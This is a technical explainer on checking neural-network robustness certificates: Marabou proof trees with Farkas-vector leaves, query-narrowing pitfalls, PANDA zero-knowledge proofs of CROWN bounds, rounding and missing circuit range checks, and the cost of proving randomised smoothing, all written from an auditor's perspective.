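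The proof file stores this argument as a tree. The root holds the network's equations and the query, the two branches hold the assumptions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and each branch ends in a leaf. A leaf contains one multiplier per equation, here (−1, −1, 1) in both halves. This list is a Farkas vector, named after the lemma that guarantees it exists. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given lower bounds lᵢ and upper bounds uᵢ, then some choice of multipliers combines the equations into a single sum Σ cᵢxᵢ that must equal zero, but whose largest possible value,

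Σ cᵢuᵢ (over positive cᵢ) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over negative cᵢ),

is negative. In the left half, the sum is x − y, so the formula uses the upper bound of x and the lower bound of y.

The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding turned the vector into (−1, −0.999, 1), the combination in the left half would be x − y + 0.001·f₂. Since f₂ is at most 1, the largest possible value is −0.499, which is negative, so the proof is still valid. The verifier can therefore use fast, rounded arithmetic as long as the program that checks the result computes carefully.

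That program, the proof checker, does the following.

1. It compares the root of the tree with the query it was asked to check.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both states of one neuron. This step would expose a tree that proved only the half with x ≥ 0.
3. It confirms every lemma, a step that follows from the shape of ReLU and that no combination of equations can express. For example, if the input of a neuron is at most 0, its output is 0.
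4. At each leaf, it combines the equations and confirms that the largest possible value is negative.

The checker must have a fixed list of rules that lemmas may use, and the auditor must make sure the owner can't add to it. The checker only multiplies, adds and compares. Isac and colleagues point out that it never needs to divide, which makes rounding errors less of a problem. They propose trusting no part of the verifier except the checker.

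A proof can be far longer than the network it describes, because each additional neuron the verifier has to split can double the number of leaves in the proof tree. No known method always produces short proofs, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, an open problem in complexity theory.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose y must stay below 0.75 for every x between −1 and 1. The model violates this requirement, because x = 1 gives y = 1. An owner can still produce a valid proof by limiting the query to x between −0.5 and 0.5. In the left half, x − y is at most 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the bound is the same in the right half. Every leaf passes, so even a perfect checker accepts the tree.

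The auditor has to write the query itself, from the test point, the radius and the committed network file, and give it to the checker separately from the proof. A checker that takes the query from the owner's proof file only confirms that the file is internally consistent.

With image classifiers, the owner has more ways to change the claim without tampering with the proof. Besides narrowing the range of a few pixels, the owner could leave out a rival class. With ten classes, a proof that covers only eight of the nine rivals doesn't rule out an attack that makes the model predict the ninth. The query also has to specify the correct label, not whichever class the model predicted. Otherwise, the owner could count points that the model reliably gets wrong towards its certified accuracy.

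The verifier can also change the claim before it starts recording the proof. In the 2022 version of Marabou, preprocessing simplified the query, and the proof covered only the simplified query. If a bug in preprocessing narrowed the range of x from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], the tree would again prove the wrong statement. An auditor can switch preprocessing off, if the verifier still finishes in time, or require a separate proof that the simplified query covers the original.

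The same problem arises when a verifier replaces a large network with a smaller one that is easier to analyse. Suppose part of a network computes 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.1). The verifier can replace this with 5·ReLU(x), which is never smaller. If the smaller network's output stays below the limit, so does the original's. A proof based on such an abstraction needs both a tree for the smaller network and a proof that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. An owner who submits only the tree has proved nothing about the original network.

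### What proof trees have cost

Isac and colleagues tested their proofs on ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 hidden neurons each, that the verification competition also uses. They checked four properties on each of 45 networks, and Marabou reported that no counterexample exists for 113 of the 180 queries. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than finding it. The 5.7% probably understates the full overhead, because they had to switch off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet record proofs.

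The 113 proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 each. A leaf for a network of this size needs roughly 300 to 600 multipliers. At eight bytes per number, the leaves of an average proof would take about 30 to 60 MB, several hundred times as much as the network's weights. The lemmas would take additional space.

Only 77 of the 1.46 million leaves failed the check, but they were spread over 16 of the 113 queries. One failed leaf invalidates the whole proof, so an auditor who rejected those queries would lose 14% of the results. Isac and colleagues instead passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that avoids rounding errors, and it confirmed each one in less than 20 seconds. The original answers were therefore right, and only the recorded multipliers were flawed. This is a sensible way to repair a proof, but the auditor then also has to trust cvc5, unless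 cvc5 also produces a proof that the checker can read.

The checker in that work was an ordinary C++ program and could make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic and was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on the ACAS Xu proofs, but it finished every example in less than 40 minutes. The leaves can be checked in parallel, so an auditor with many processor cores could finish much sooner.

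Imandra can also prove statements about the checker itself, most importantly that if the checker accepts a Farkas vector, no input satisfies the equations and bounds at that leaf. When Desmartin and colleagues published, they had proved only some supporting facts from linear algebra. An auditor should therefore ask which parts of a checker have been proved correct. It should also ask about the settings, because this checker has a faster mode that accepts lemmas without checking them. An owner who knows that the auditor uses this mode could put anything into a lemma.

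Proofs have since become smaller. During a run, a verifier derives many lemmas it doesn't need, and early versions stored all of them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes them while the verifier is still running. Each time the verifier finishes a leaf, the method checks which bounds the Farkas vector uses. In the example above, x − y uses only the upper bound of x and the lower bound of y, so any lemma that tightened another bound is unnecessary for that leaf. The method then traces the remaining lemmas back to the earlier ones they depend on and looks for ways to use fewer.

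The best version of the method made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut the checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. An auditor doesn't have to trust the removal step, because if it deletes a lemma that a leaf needs, that leaf fails the check. The owner could lose a result through such a mistake, but it can't produce a false one. The method can't remove leaves, so a proof with millions of leaves stays large.

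These proofs assume that the network computes with exact numbers, so they don't cover rounding errors in the model that customers use. The published ACAS Xu experiments also use much smaller networks than most image classifiers. Before requiring proof trees, an auditor should find out whether the owner's verifier can produce them for a network as large as the one being certified, because an honest owner may be unable to comply.

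### Checking bounds on a hidden model

A checker needs the network's weights to check a proof tree, because they are part of the equations at the root. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret needs a zero-knowledge proof. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues built such a system, PANDA, in *Certified but Private* (2026). It proves that the owner correctly carried out CROWN, the bounding method at the core of α,β-CROWN, but doesn't prove a whole tree of cases.

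CROWN bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and then adds up the lines. In the example network, each neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1. Over that range, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, with equality at both ends. The first neuron is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (−x + 1)/2. These two lines sum to 1 for every x, so y can't reach 1.5, and CROWN settles the query without splitting it.

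For a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with one of its lines and multiplies by the weights of the layer before, until the output has a bound that depends only on the input. It must repeat this backward pass for every layer, because each layer's lines depend on the ranges of its neurons.

In PANDA, the owner runs CROWN as usual, then commits to the weights and every intermediate result. The zero-knowledge proof shows that these values are consistent with each other. Finding good lines to bound the activation functions can take a long search, but the proof only has to show that the chosen lines are valid bounds. This is easy for ReLU because its curve bends only upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends of the input range never falls below it in between.

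Other neurons use S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. The gap between a line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where both have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at two points at most, so checking four points, the two ends and the two equal-slope points, is enough to cover the whole range. Zhong and colleagues write the four conditions so that the proof doesn't reveal whether the equal-slope points lie inside the range, which would leak information about the weights.

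The table gives average times on a single processor core for networks that recognise handwritten digits.

| Network | Weights | CROWN alone | Making the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons, ReLU | 16,000 | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons each, ReLU | 1.9 million | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons each, ReLU | 2.9 million | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
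| the same, sigmoid | 2.9 million | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| the same, tanh | 2.9 million | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

FairProof, the earlier system that certifies fairness for individual customers, can also prove robustness, but its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. When Zhong and colleagues ran it on the smallest network in the table, it had not finished after an hour on four of five test points, and it ran out of memory at 512 GB on the fifth.

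For the largest ReLU network, generating PANDA proofs for 59 test points would take about 3.7 hours on one core. Proofs for 10,000 points would take 26 days to generate and another 27 hours to check, and would fill 170 GB. The work divides easily among many cores, though Zhong and colleagues allowed up to 72 GB of memory per core. An auditor who may see the weights could run CROWN on the same 10,000 points in little more than an hour. PANDA therefore makes sense only if the owner has a good reason to hide the weights.

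The published program doesn't hide them yet. Zhong and colleagues used simpler versions of the cryptographic building blocks that prove correctness but don't guarantee secrecy, and they warn against using the program with confidential models. They estimate that versions that guarantee secrecy would lengthen the proving time only by a small constant factor.

CROWN without case splits also proves less than a complete verifier. It certified only 3 of 100 test points on a benchmark for detecting text written by robots, and 54 of 100 on one with medical questions. Some of the remaining points may have real counterexamples, but a complete verifier might have certified others. An owner who relies on PANDA may therefore get a certified accuracy much lower than its model's true robust accuracy, though this error is safe for the relying party.

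### Rounding inside the proof

PANDA's quantisation is a more serious problem for the relying party. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA multiplies each weight and bound by a scaling factor and rounds the result to 14 bits. The proof is therefore about the rounded calculation. Zhong and colleagues state that they have not shown that this calculation guarantees robustness for either the original network or the rounded one.

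One concern is that PANDA always rounds down when it changes the scaling factor. This is safe for a lower bound, but it can put an upper bound slightly below the true maximum. A long calculation contains many of these rounding steps.

Rounding moved the final bounds by at most about 6% on the digit networks, but by up to 12.6% on a tiny fairness model rounded to 8 bits. In the reported experiment, PANDA certified every point that CROWN had certified, so honest owners lost no certificates to rounding. The experiment did not test for false certificates, which would show up at points where CROWN finds no proof, because PANDA was run only on points that CROWN had already certified.

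The experiment also used ordinary networks. A dishonest owner can choose weights that make the rounding errors add up in its favour, just as an owner can build a network that exploits rounding on a particular machine. An auditor could test for this by taking networks with planted counterexamples, such as those in SoundnessBench, and trying to get a false proof of robustness accepted. It could also demand a safety margin. The public part of a PANDA proof contains a limit that the bounds must satisfy, and the auditor can set it so that the correct class must win by a clear margin. Nobody has yet worked out how large the margin must be for a guarantee.

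Azkaban is another system from 2026. According to Zhong and colleagues, it accounts for rounding in a way that provably keeps the result valid, but it takes longer to make a proof, and the proofs are much larger. It still seems the better choice for audits, where other people rely on the certificate.

### What the owner learns from each proof

The owner and the auditor must agree on the test point and the radius before the owner can start the proof. PANDA hides the model from the auditor, but the owner sees the test point. The auditor should therefore release the points only after the owner has committed to its weights, and draw new ones for every attempt.

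SecureCROWN hides the test point by having the owner and the auditor carry out the CROWN calculation jointly, without showing each other their data. Zhong and colleagues note that its security assumes the owner's server follows the protocol. That makes it unsuitable for an audit in which the owner may be dishonest. The calculation also leaves no proof that a relying party could check later.

The auditor must also compare the commitment in each proof with the one the owner registered at the start. Because PANDA rounds the weights, the owner should register a commitment to the rounded weights and, ideally, sell the model in that form. PANDA also makes the number and size of the layers public. An owner who wants to hide them can add dummy layers, but this slows the proofs.

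### Missing checks in a zero-knowledge circuit

To make a zero-knowledge proof, a program first translates the calculation into a long list of equations, called a circuit. The owner then proves that it knows secret values that satisfy all of them. If the list is missing a necessary equation, the owner can fill in false values and still make a proof that the auditor's software accepts. The auditor can't see the secret values, so it can't tell that they are false.

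The equations in a circuit allow only addition and multiplication, so the circuit expresses "500 divided by 100" as 500 = 100·q + r, where the owner supplies the quotient q and the remainder r. The correct values are q = 5 and r = 0, but the equation also accepts q = 900 and r = −89,500. The circuit must therefore also check that r lies between 0 and 99. PANDA divides this way each time it changes a scaling factor, so without that check an owner could set PANDA's bounds to almost anything.

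Comparisons also need care. Circuits calculate with whole numbers that start again from zero when they reach a very large prime, so a small negative number is stored as a very large positive one. For example, if the limit is 1.5 and the owner's bound is 2, the limit minus the bound is −0.5, which the circuit scales to a whole number and stores as a value just below the prime. Only an explicit range check can distinguish this value from a genuine positive number.

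*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a reason why such checks disappear. Range checks take up a large part of many circuits, and some are unnecessary because other equations already imply them. Removing these makes proofs faster, but two checks can each be unnecessary only as long as the other one is there. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. Either range check can be removed, since the other one and the equation imply it, but removing both makes the circuit also accept x = −5 and y = 15.

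Their tool removes a check only if it can still derive the same fact from what remains, without circular reasoning. They applied it to neural networks that two existing frameworks, ezkl and zkml, had translated into circuits. It removed between 3% and 49% of the equations and shortened proving time by between 1% and 73%. These savings give even an honest owner a good reason to edit its circuit. Exact methods are too slow to replace the tool. A general solver given 24 hours per circuit finished only the smallest of five, which had 116 equations and took 11.4 hours. The circuits for real models had up to 25 million equations.

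Xue and colleagues also wrote a machine-checked proof that the removals are safe, meaning that the shortened circuit accepts the same secret values as the original. But if the original lacked a check, the shortened one lacks it too. They found such gaps in circomlib-ml, a public collection of building blocks for neural networks, when they looked for circuits to compare with other tools. It leaves out checks that are needed to stop forgeries, and they had to add them.

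An auditor should therefore generate the circuit itself, from public source code and the agreed network architecture, rather than accept the owner's. It can run an existing analyser that lists values in the circuit that no equation restricts. It can also try to cheat as a dishonest owner might, by changing one secret value at a time and checking whether the software still accepts the proof. Such tests find some gaps but can't show that there are none. For PANDA, the software that checks the proofs must also determine independently which partial proofs are required. If it checked only the ones it received, an owner could leave out an unfavourable one.

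The checker for a zero-knowledge proof is harder to trust than the checker for a proof tree. An engineer can read the proof-tree checker in full because it mostly adds up rows of numbers. The zero-knowledge checker depends on a circuit with thousands or millions of equations and on the cryptography that turns the circuit into a proof. If the owner is willing to show the auditor its weights, a proof tree or a second run of the verifier gives stronger evidence for less work.

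### Why randomised smoothing has no short proof

A single Farkas vector covers infinitely many inputs because the network is a set of linear equations within each leaf. The votes in randomised smoothing cannot be checked this way, because each of the 100,000 noisy copies of the input can switch a different combination of neurons on and off. Confirming the count requires running the network on every copy or trusting somebody who did.

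Trying to prove directly that at least, say, 99% of all possible noisy copies receive the winning class is unlikely to help. A verifier would have to cover nearly the whole noise cloud, which is far larger than the small region around a test point that verifiers normally handle, and people use smoothing mainly for networks that are already too large for a verifier.

The remaining option is a zero-knowledge proof for each vote. Nobody seems to have published such a system for smoothing, but measurements by Xue and colleagues suggest how much computation it would need. With ezkl, proving one run of LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, took 298 seconds of processor time, and proving one run of MobileNet-v2, an image classifier designed for phones, took 9,545 seconds.

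| Network | One vote | All 100,000 votes for one test point | 30,000 random votes for the whole audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 5 minutes | 345 days | 103 days |
| MobileNet-v2 | 2.7 hours | 30 years | 9 years |

These are processor times, so 64 cores in parallel would need about five days for one LeNet-5 test point if they had enough memory. Removing unnecessary checks would cut the LeNet-5 times by about a third and the MobileNet-v2 times by only 4%. Checking one LeNet-5 proof took 2.33 seconds, so an auditor would need 2.7 days to check 100,000 of them. An auditor with the weights could rerun the votes in a tiny fraction of that time.

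The last column shows the replay of random votes adapted to a hidden model. The auditor picks 30,000 entries from the committed log and, instead of replaying them, asks for a proof that the committed model gave the logged answer to each of those noisy copies. The chance of finding a false vote is the same as with a replay. On 64 cores, the proofs would take less than two days for LeNet-5 and about seven weeks for MobileNet-v2. This looks feasible for a small confidential model, although the owner has to reveal all its votes.

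Rounding does less harm here than in PANDA. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, so the owner can define the rounded network as the model to certify. The service must then use that network for its customers. Whole-number arithmetic also gives the same result on every machine, so the auditor doesn't have to tolerate mismatches that arise without cheating.
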